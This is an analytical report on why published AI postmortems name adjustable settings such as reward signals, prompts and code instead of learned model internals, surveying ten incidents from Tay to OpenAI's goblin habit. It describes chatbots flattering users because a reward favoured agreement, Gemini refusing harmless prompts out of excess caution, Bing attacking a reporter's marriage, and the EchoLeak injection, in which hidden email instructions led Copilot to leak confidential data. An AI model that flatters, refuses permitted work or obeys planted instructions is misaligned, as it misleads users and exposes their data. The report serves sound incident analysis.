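# Why AI postmortems blame controllable levers rather than model internals

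## What is an AI postmortem, and what could it name as a cause?

An AI postmortem is a published account of how and why an AI system misbehaved. The developer usually writes it, though sometimes an outside investigator does. The incident might involve a chatbot that starts praising bad ideas, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that breaks into a machine it should not have accessed. The stated cause is usually something the developer can change, such as an instruction, a score that steers training, faulty code or a missing test, and rarely something the model has learned. This matters because a developer who fixes a setting without knowing what the model learned from it may not know whether the behaviour has gone.

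### Where the form comes from

In medicine, a postmortem is an examination of a body to find the cause of death. According to O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers, software teams borrowed the word because some of them think of a stopped process as dead. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, from the company's guide to running large online services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what engineers did to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. Google's engineers write one after events such as data loss or an outage that users notice. Senior colleagues review the draft and may ask whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep".

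Google asks for postmortems to be blameless, meaning that they identify causes without indicting any person or team, and it traces the practice to healthcare and avionics. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, applies the same idea to air accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The investigating state must also make its final report public, within twelve months if possible. If the report takes longer, ICAO requires a public interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

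A postmortem can serve three purposes. It records how engineers restored the service, so that the next team can do it faster. It should also help prevent a recurrence, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls the main goal of incident analysis. Finally, it accounts to people outside the company for what happened. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice on the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents, lists risk detection and accountability among the duty's aims. Restoring a service and preventing a repeat both require something that somebody can change. A company can do both without knowing exactly how the failure arose, provided that the fix works, but an honest account to the public may need more than a working fix.

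The postmortem format reached AI largely unchanged. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that it reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", except that the incident was a personality bug. Willison (2025) had found the company's earlier statement thin. One assumption behind the format may not carry over so easily. According to Google's chapter, "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes." Those two categories cover nearly everything that can cause a server crash. A trained model doesn't fit well into either, because it is part of the system but nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

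### From training data to an answer

A chatbot's behaviour results from a sequence of steps, and at each step a developer sets some things while others are learned or come from outside.

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects and filters an enormous body of text, chooses the model's architecture (the layout of its computations) and sets a training goal. For a language model, the goal is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that continues "to be or not to" with "the". Because the error is large, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "be" more likely in that place and "the" less likely. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's many small processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),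 written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the model forms abstract features of the data that no programmer specified, and they may not be the features the developer had in mind. CSET mentions a medical model, trained on chest X-rays, that learned to predict disease from the watermark of the hospital that took the image.

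The result is a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, written by people or other models. The developer picks the examples, but what the model learns from them, such as a fact, a tone of voice or a habit of agreeing, again depends on how its weights change.

Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI describes giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them, and updating the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as being correct, being safe, and pleasing users. Developers choose the signals and how much each one counts. The model learns whatever raises the total score, which may differ from what the developers wanted to encourage. Behavior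 rewarded in one context can also spread to others. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reports that it had rewarded a playful style only under one optional personality, but the resulting tendency to use goblin metaphors also appeared in answers without that personality.

The reward signal is used during training but not when the chatbot is running. Whatever effect it had is now in the weights, which produce behaviour through activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Weights and activations together are the *model internals*. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights or train them further, but cannot find the line responsible for flattery and delete it, as a programmer might. Targeted edits are possible, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites work in which some of these edits made models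 measurably worse at other tasks.

The remaining steps happen each time someone uses the product and usually don't change the weights. The developer places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. Serving code passes the combined text to the model, chooses among the likely next words, filters harmful inputs and outputs, and connects the model to tools such as web search. Ezell and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean the part of this code that structures the model's inputs and outputs and manages its use of tools. A system prompt can be changed quickly. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, while the full return to the previous model, begun the next day, took about 24 hours. The user's text comes last, and the developer can filter it but does not write it. Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning in words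 before they answer or act. This can help investigators, but it is another output of the model and does not always match the computation that led to the answer.

A *lever* is any factor the developer sets and can change directly: the system prompt, reward signals, training data, code, serving settings, tests, or limits on what the system may access. The features a model forms in training are not levers, though levers shape them.

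### One failure, four explanations

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and a week later users notice it praising everything. When a man describes a plan to put his savings into a café on a street with no foot traffic, the chatbot calls the plan inspired. The company withdraws the update and begins writing a postmortem. What should it give as the cause?

The postmortem could name a missing test as the cause. Before release, the company tested the new version for mathematical ability, coding and dangerous content, but nobody checked whether it would agree with a user who was wrong. This is an *evaluation gap*, meaning that no pre-release test covered the behaviour. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase more broadly, for the general failure of pre-release tests to predict real-world performance.) Release records would be enough to show that the test was missing, and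 the company could fix the gap by writing one.

Or the company could name a reward signal. The update added a score based on how often users pressed the thumbs-up button. Users press it more often for agreeable answers, so reinforcement learning made those answers more common. To check this properly, the company would run an *ablation*, which means removing one factor to see what changes. It would train again without the thumbs-up score and see whether the flattery disappears. The word also covers removing part of a prompt or a component of the activations.

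A postmortem could also name a *disposition*, a stable tendency of the model to behave in a certain way, without claiming what inside the model produces it. The updated model, for instance, sides with whoever it is talking to, whether about cafés, poems or tax law, and does so more when the user sounds invested. Naming this disposition does more than relabel the problem, even though it amounts to saying that the chatbot flattered the man because it tends to flatter. It groups scattered complaints into one pattern and predicts where the next will come from, and investigators can test that prediction with new questions.

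Finally, the company could name a *learned representation*, a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, trait or goal and affects what the model does. For example, it might claim that a pattern corresponding to sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) has become much stronger since the update whenever a user states an opinion. It might also claim that suppressing this pattern makes the praise stop. Researchers find such patterns through *interpretability*, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals.

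Explanations of this last kind have some basis in research. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a disposition and look for the representation behind it. They prompt a model to give sycophantic answers and then the opposite, and use a second model to discard answers that fail to show the intended trait. They then average the activations at one layer over each set. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, v = h⁺ − h⁻, in the space of possible activations. When they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, its answers become more sycophantic. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, they could extract usable directions for such traits after only 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from the base model still worked on the finished assistant.

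If that result holds for larger models, the thumbs-up reward would have strengthened a tendency to flatter that the model had already picked up from its training text, rather than creating one. The researchers describe the effect of later training in general in roughly this way (in OLMo-3 itself, one stage of that training reduced sycophancy). However, the evidence comes from two fairly small open models. It also shows only that a direction can produce flattery when somebody adds it by hand, and an investigator would need more evidence to show that the direction produced the answer about the café.

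All four explanations can be true of the same incident. The thumbs-up score raised the ratings of agreeable answers, and the updates that followed changed the model's weights. The changed weights made the sycophancy pattern stronger when users gave opinions, so the model tended to agree with people, including the man with the café. A reward signal affects behaviour only through what the model learns. The missing test explains why the flattery reached the public, but a better test would not have changed the model itself. Conflict arises between rival explanations of the same kind. If the company also gave the chatbot a memory of past conversations in that update, the postmortem may blame the thumbs-up score when the memory caused the flattery. It would then be wrong about the cause even if the explanations based on dispositions and representations were true.

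Ezell and colleagues base their framework for AI agents on a similar causal chain. System factors, such as training data or the system prompt, and contextual factors, such as a malicious web page, lead to what they call cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm. Despite the name, they define these errors as observable flaws in what the agent does, which makes them more like dispositions than representations. But they add that investigators of severe incidents may need access to the model itself, partly to learn "which concepts or features explain a model's behavior".

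Official forms mostly require less. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a model's provider sends the EU's AI Office a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. The OECD's framework allows more detail, since reporters can elaborate on failures in the data, model or system. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether incident reports should support causal analysis or only flag events that deserve a closer look. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide how far to trace a cause.

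Philosophers use the term *causal selection* for picking one of the many conditions that an event depended on and calling it "the cause". Since the explanations do not exclude one another, we need to ask why investigators of AI failures so often select a lever and trace the causes no further. One answer is that postmortems name levers because levers are the real causes. Another is that interpretability cannot yet supply a better explanation, or at least not one that an investigator could defend. A third, less charitable answer is that companies prefer to describe their failures as fixable, and a setting is easier to fix than something a model has learned. A fourth is that practical investigators in any field stop at what they can change.

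## What have published postmortems named as the cause?

In seven of ten public explanations of AI failures, dating from 2016 to 2026, the developer mainly blamed something it controlled, such as a system prompt, a reward signal or serving code. In the other three, the developer mainly blamed something outside the company, such as hostile users or unreliable web pages. No developer named a learned representation as a cause, though two said a tendency of the model was part of the cause.

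The selection and tally are original to this report. Each of the ten cases involves an AI product whose output drew public complaints and whose developer publicly gave a cause. They are well-known cases, not a random sample. The quoted causes are in the developers' own words, although the quotations for Tay and Grok come from writers who reproduced the statements. Ordinary outages are excluded. OpenAI (2024) traced a June 2024 outage, in which most ChatGPT requests failed at one point, to faults in its serving systems. Nobody would look for a learned representation behind such a failure, so including outages would make the pattern look stronger than it is. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are also excluded, because they raise the further question of how far investigators can infer an agent's goals.

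### From Tay to AI Overviews

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on March 23, 2016. Within hours the bot was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and it eventually produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek the next day that "a coordinated effort by some users" was responsible. That Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and accepted some of the blame on Microsoft's behalf (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*). He added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this one.

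Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. Durusau wondered whether it was simply that Tay did not understand. It may also have been the way Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model, which Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes. If Tay only repeated what users typed, a filter on repeated text might have solved the problem without anyone needing to ask what Tay had learned. But if Tay had absorbed the abuse and was composing its own, the attackers had changed the model in a way that would last after they left. eWeek describes both kinds of behaviour, and Lee's explanation is compatible with either.

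In February 2023 Microsoft was again explaining a chatbot, one it had added to its Bing search engine for a limited group of testers. *Bing Unbound* recounts how a New York Times reporter discussed psychology with the bot and asked about its inner desires. The bot declared its love for him and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft gave two reasons for such replies. In sessions of fifteen or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to answer in the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

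Long sessions are a plausible cause. The conversation so far is part of the model's input, and CSET notes that a single misleading message can affect replies many turns later. Microsoft limited users to five inputs per session and 50 sessions a day, then raised the limits to six and 60. It also added a switch that let people choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. However, limiting session length would help under almost any explanation in which the trouble builds up over a conversation, so it could work even if Microsoft's account is wrong. That account also doesn't explain much about what the bot wrote. If the bot was confused by the question, we would expect muddled answers, and if it was mirroring the user, we would expect affection towards an affectionate user. Neither obviously explains why it went from discussing psychology to attacking the reporter's marriage.

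On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to answer users with what Gizmodo called gibberish. According to the log in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced an investigation and, seven minutes later, announced that it had identified the problem. OpenAI had introduced a change meant to improve the user experience. After the change, its inference kernels (small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, or GPUs) gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. A language model handles each token as a number, so these errors made ChatGPT select slightly wrong numbers, which came out as meaningless strings of words. OpenAI rolled out a fix and confirmed that the problem was gone.

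OpenAI's explanation was about as complete as readers could ask for. It described a mechanism that would produce exactly the symptom users saw, and the symptom disappeared with the fix. The faulty arithmetic must have made the activations wrong too, but nothing the model had *learned* was at fault, so an account of its learned representations would have added nothing.

Google had a less straightforward failure that same week, when its Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, named two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might ask for something like a picture of football players. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that this tuning "failed to account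 for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Google switched off images of people and promised to test the feature extensively before restoring them.

"Tuning" could mean further training, which would change the weights, or adding instructions to each request, which would leave them unchanged. Raghavan does not say which he means. He names no lever for the excessive caution and says only that it developed "over time". A model's weights do not change by themselves after training, so if Gemini became more cautious, presumably somebody at Google had changed something that Raghavan does not identify.

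In May 2024 Google gave all US users AI Overviews, which are search summaries that a language model writes. People soon shared odd ones, including a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its postmortem, *AI Overviews*, Google said the feature does not generally "hallucinate", or make things up, because Google built it to show only information that top web results support. Google said that when a summary is wrong, the system has usually misread the query or the language of a web page, or there was little good information to find. Its main example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for until screenshots of the answer spread. One of the few pages to address the question was a satirical one that a geological software company had republished, and the overview linked to that copy. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

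Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on the use of satire and forum posts that might mislead. It also reported that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview had produced content that broke its policies, but an answer about rocks could be wrong without breaking them.

This explanation is unusually easy to check, because the satirical page exists and the overview linked to it. It also explains why testing didn't catch the problem, since Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries, which were unlikely to include one that nobody asked. But a person reading the same page would probably have seen the joke, and a shortage of serious pages about eating rocks doesn't explain why the system failed to recognize the satire. Google did list "our ability to interpret nonsensical queries and satirical content"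 among the areas to improve. The fixes it described mostly keep difficult material away from the model, which may well be sensible, but they don't explain why the model interprets that material poorly.

### The ten explanations together

The remaining five explanations date from 2025 and 2026. Two are from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about its chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt, and SpaceDaily listed the company's remedies. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the statement, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* covers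 xAI's response. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers a period when its chatbot, Claude, gave degraded answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic was changing its internal processes as a result. The last two are OpenAI's accounts of ChatGPT's flattery and of its models' goblin habit.

| Incident | Explained in | Cause in the developer's words | Kind of cause | Learned representation named? | Remedy announced |
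|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's offensive tweets | March 2016 | Microsoft, quoted by Durusau: "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" | Context (hostile users), with an oversight by the company | No | A promise to "take this lesson forward" |
| Bing's hostile and amorous replies | February 2023 | Microsoft: "Very long chat sessions can confuse the model" | Context (session length, user's tone) | No, but a disposition | Limits on session length, a choice of tone |
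| ChatGPT's nonsense output | February 2024 | OpenAI: "inference kernels produced incorrect results" | Serving code | No | Corrected code |
| Gemini's images of people | February 2024 | Raghavan: tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" | Tuning | No, but a disposition | Feature paused, more testing |
| AI Overviews' bad advice | May 2024 | Google: "misinterpreting queries" or "not having a lot of great information available" | Context (web content), with misread queries | No | Filters on queries and sources |
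| ChatGPT's flattery | May 2025 | OpenAI: "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" | Reward signals, with an evaluation gap | No | Return to the earlier model, new tests |
| Grok on "white genocide" | May 2025 | xAI, in 404 Media: "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt" | System prompt | No | Public prompts, new review process, constant monitoring |
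| Grok's praise of Hitler | July 2025 | xAI, in KOST 103.5: "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" | Code | No | Old code removed, system restructured, prompt published |
| Claude's degraded answers | September 2025 | Anthropic: "three infrastructure bugs" | Serving infrastructure | No | Bugs fixed, processes changed |
| The goblin habit | April 2026 | OpenAI: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" | Reward signal | No | Reward removed, training data filtered, prompt instruction added |

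The evidence that developers do not name representations as causes is stronger than the evidence that they blame levers. For Tay, Bing and AI Overviews, the main cause was something no developer sets, although the companies behind Bing and AI Overviews responded by changing things they did control. In all five explanations from 2025 onwards, companies named levers. That might reflect a change in how companies investigate, but with ten cases it could easily be chance.

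Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Raghavan gave the excessive caution as much weight as the tuning, and OpenAI wrote at length about both the reward signals and its lack of tests for flattery. Counting every cause mentioned, instead of only the main one, would change the totals for most categories, but the total for learned representations would still be zero.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, offers a larger sample. It applies a standard taxonomy of failure causes to some of its entries, including *Incident 642*, on ChatGPT's gibberish. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the archive classifies technical causes from public information. For instance, it attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", whereas fuller records might reveal whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training. The labels therefore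 reflect what outsiders infer about failures, and developers might give quite different causes.

Writers with no product to defend name similar causes. CSET's guide to surprising AI behaviour lists five sources: the data, the training goal, the architecture, the surrounding system and the context of the conversation. Its example of an X-ray model that relied on hospital watermarks comes close to describing something the model learned, but CSET classifies it as a data problem.

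### Which failures get an explanation

Published explanations show what developers choose to disclose, which may differ from what usually goes wrong. Developers may be more willing to explain a failure when they have found a clear cause, since a company that had found only a vague change in its model's character would have less to share. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the Claude bugs justified an exception.

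Some failures get no clear explanation. In May 2025, around the time of the "white genocide" replies, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same unauthorised prompt change was responsible, so the incident cannot be listed in a table of causes. xAI was not generally reluctant to give such explanations, since it had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February.

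Selection can also work in the opposite direction, by keeping easily traced bugs out of published postmortems. OpenAI contrasts the goblin habit with bugs that show up in a failed test or an odd training metric and "point back to a specific change". These bugs have the clearest causes, but developers can presumably fix many of them before the public notices. OpenAI wrote an article about the goblin habit partly because it was hard to trace.

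Millions of people had heard about the most notorious incidents, involving Tay, Bing and Gemini, so the companies had to say something whether or not they understood what had happened. Their explanations are the vaguest: an unspecified "vulnerability", a model that long sessions "confuse", and a model that became too cautious. The detailed accounts of faulty code concern failures with a definite technical cause. This is roughly what we would expect if developers are more forthcoming when they find a definite cause. If so, published postmortems overstate how often AI failures have one.

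Outsiders can do little to correct for this. Ezell and colleagues say developers' internal analysis is mostly non-public and unstandardised, with no external validation. They also think developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

### What investigators would need to look further

The causal chain used by Ezell and colleagues is a way to describe how far each explanation goes. It runs from system and contextual factors to cognitive errors. They borrowed the idea from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organisation to the pilot's mistake. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, while contextual factors vary with the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

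The researchers give the example of a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that subscriptions mean charging customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or write the right code but leave out error handling (action).

Most of the ten explanations concern system factors, and those for Tay, Bing and AI Overviews mainly concern context. Three also mention cognitive errors: Bing lost track of the question, Gemini treated harmless prompts as sensitive, and AI Overviews misread queries. So developers do sometimes name the cause closest to the harm. But cognitive errors are by definition observable, so a developer can name one without examining the model's activations.

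Ezell and colleagues' list of useful evidence reflects this. Its eighteen entries range from user prompts and reasoning traces to change logs and tool errors, but they do not include recorded activations. This omission matters less than it might seem, because an investigator who has the weights, the exact input and the original settings can run the model again and compute the activations. The list includes model access and details such as the version and random seeds largely for this kind of reconstruction. For severe incidents, that access could extend to the model's internals (*white-box* access).

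Reconstructing a failure depends on what developers keep. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. An investigator who arrived after two months might have no input to run. The investigator would also need matching hardware and software. Someone who reran the questions from ChatGPT's February 2024 fault on correctly functioning GPUs would have got ordinary answers.

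Ezell and colleagues' own case study shows how much can remain unknown without such access. It concerns EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal that person's confidential data without the person doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the scaffolding had not caught the malicious text. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A better filter would help in both cases. But if an attacker got past the filter, the difference would matter a good deal, because training a model to recognise attacks would not help if it already recognised them.

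To decide between the two, the researchers ask for activity logs, reasoning traces and documentation of Copilot's defences. Reasoning traces might settle the matter if the model had written that the email looked suspicious, but otherwise an investigator would still not know, since a chain of thought can leave out what drove the answer.

### Tendencies of the model

Bing and Gemini are the nearest exceptions to the pattern, because Microsoft and Google each named a disposition of the model as part of the cause. Microsoft wrote that the model "tries to respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked", and Google's Raghavan wrote that Gemini was excessively cautious. OpenAI also described dispositions in ChatGPT, which it called "noticeably more sycophantic" after the 2025 update, and in GPT-5.5, which had "an odd affinity for goblin metaphors". But OpenAI treated these dispositions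 mainly as effects to be explained, and attributed them mostly to reward signals.

Musk attributed Grok's praise of Hitler to the bot's disposition. He posted on July 9, 2025, that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget. Within days, xAI instead blamed a code path and described the problem as "independent of the underlying language model". The two explanations may be compatible, since a change in the code could have made Grok more compliant, but xAI gave only the code path as the official root cause.

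Naming a disposition, such as overcaution, does not identify a representation, because different internal causes can produce the same tendency. Suppose Gemini refused to draw an ordinary scene. A pattern in its activations that represents sensitive topics might have become active when it should not have. Or that pattern might have worked properly, but the model had learned to refuse at the slightest hint of sensitivity. Or the model might have drawn the scene if a separate filter had not rejected the request. Users would have called Gemini overcautious in all three cases, but Google would have needed a different repair for each.

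Raghavan's explanation comes closest of any in the table to describing something inside a model. He said the model was "wrongly interpreting" harmless prompts as sensitive, which best fits a misfiring pattern. But he cites no measurement and may have inferred the misinterpretation from the refusals. To support a claim about a representation, Google would have had to find that pattern and suppress it to see whether the refusals stopped. Developers have published some measurements of model internals in system cards, the technical documents they release with new models, but none in these ten explanations.

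## How does an investigation trace a model's habit to a reward signal?

Two of the ten explanations attribute the problem to reward signals, and OpenAI wrote both. A reward signal leaves no faulty line of code to find, so investigators have to infer its effect from what the model writes during and after training. OpenAI did this in some detail for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and more briefly for its flattery. Both times it found a plausible cause, but it did not publish the experiment that would best confirm it, repeating the training without the suspected reward.

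### From a word count to a personality

The goblin investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

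These counts make it unlikely that the researcher had just noticed a coincidence. They are weak evidence about the cause, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways, and users might also have started talking about goblins more. OpenAI also doesn't give absolute rates or confidence intervals, as Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. A 175% rise could take a word from 4 answers in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, or from 4 in 100 to 11 in 100. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

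The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. OpenAI analysed ChatGPT's traffic again and found them clustered among users who had selected an optional personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions.

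Those two shares allow a comparison that OpenAI does not make. If ChatGPT gave N responses containing M mentions in total, the average number of mentions per response was:

- with Nerdy: 0.667M ÷ 0.025N ≈ 26.7 × M/N
- without Nerdy: 0.333M ÷ 0.975N ≈ 0.34 × M/N

Dividing the first by the second gives about 78, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as other responses.

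OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly, and a ratio of 78 makes that hard to dispute. But the ratio does not show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may be more likely to ask about fantasy games, where goblins are common. The system prompt asked for playful language, which could also have produced the goblins by itself, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt "partially explained" them. However, an unchanged prompt would not make the habit grow from one model to the next, which led OpenAI to suspect the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions.

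### From the personality to its reward

OpenAI next looked at answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. One reward signal stood out because it tended to score the answers containing either word higher, which it did in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had designed that signal to encourage the Nerdy personality.

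Comparing answers to the same task was sensible, because goblins might have turned up mostly in easy tasks, where answers score well with or without them. But two answers to the same task usually differ by more than one word. An answer that calls a software bug a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. To test whether the word itself raised the score, an investigator could change "goblin" to "bug", leave the rest of the answer alone, and score it again. OpenAI does not report such a test.

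The result of such a test would affect the repair. If the reward favoured the word itself, removing goblins from the training data might be enough. If it favoured whimsy in general, the model could replace goblins with another whimsical habit, as Bogdanovici expects. OpenAI had already found that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

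The 76.2% figure also shows only how often the reward favoured creature words, not by how much, and a tiny advantage in most datasets would matter less than a large one in a few. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if the signal had been chosen in advance, but weaker if it had been picked because it looked unusual among many. Here the ChatGPT traffic pointed to Nerdy before the audit pointed to its reward, which makes a fluke less likely.

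Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens things the model already writes at least occasionally, so even a reward that strongly favoured goblin metaphors could not explain where the first one came from. Something earlier, perhaps the fantasy and programmers' slang in its pretraining text, must have led the model to write them. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 but does not discuss its origin.

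### Why the goblins spread

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To check whether the style was spreading beyond that prompt, the company tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 3 answers in 100 to 9, the rate without it might have gone from 4 in 10,000 to about 12.

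OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from Nerdy training. The parallel rise shows that something in training was increasing creature words outside the Nerdy condition. It also weakens the idea that users with a taste for fantasy were responsible, since these samples came from training and not from ChatGPT's traffic. But another reward signal that applied to all answers and slightly favoured colourful metaphors could have raised both rates, producing much the same pattern. A second run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, because under OpenAI's explanation the rate outside Nerdy should stay roughly flat.

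OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model writes more answers of that kind. Developers then use some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. This could explain how the habit outlasted its original cause, because the model learns to copy goblin examples in the fine-tuning data whether or not any reward still favours creatures.

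The evidence for the loop is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". So the habit could pass from one stage of training to the next. However, OpenAI gives no count and no comparison with older data, and a large dataset would contain some mentions of goblins anyway, because people ask for stories about them. Bogdanovici asks how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data, and how much from users who had begun to imitate the model. OpenAI's article doesn't contain the numbers to answer that.

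OpenAI does not explain why a reward given under one prompt affected answers under others. It says only that reinforcement learning "does not guarantee" that a behaviour stays in the condition where it was learned. Later experiments on small models suggest that earlier training makes a difference. OpenAI also does not identify what in the model produces the habit. It might be a preference for particular words, a broader taste for whimsical imagery, or part of a playful character that the model adopts to some extent under every prompt. OpenAI examined outputs, reward scores and training data, but distinguishing these possibilities would probably require examining the model's activations too.

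### What happened when OpenAI intervened

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI shows the drop on a chart and attributes it to the retirement. If former Nerdy users then got goblins at the same rate as everyone else, the shares given earlier imply that mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. The retirement was an ablation of the prompt only, so it could not undo the reward's effect on the weights.

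OpenAI never released the next model, GPT-5.5, with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers excluded. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The increase fits the feedback loop well and rules out the Nerdy prompt as the only explanation. It is weaker evidence about the reward, because GPT-5.5 presumably differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways.

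For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. The need for this instruction implies that the model still had the tendency. As a joke, OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins deleted from the instructions, so that users can "let the creatures run free". The command lets people outside the company compare the model's behaviour with and without the instruction, but they can't run the same comparison for the reward signal.

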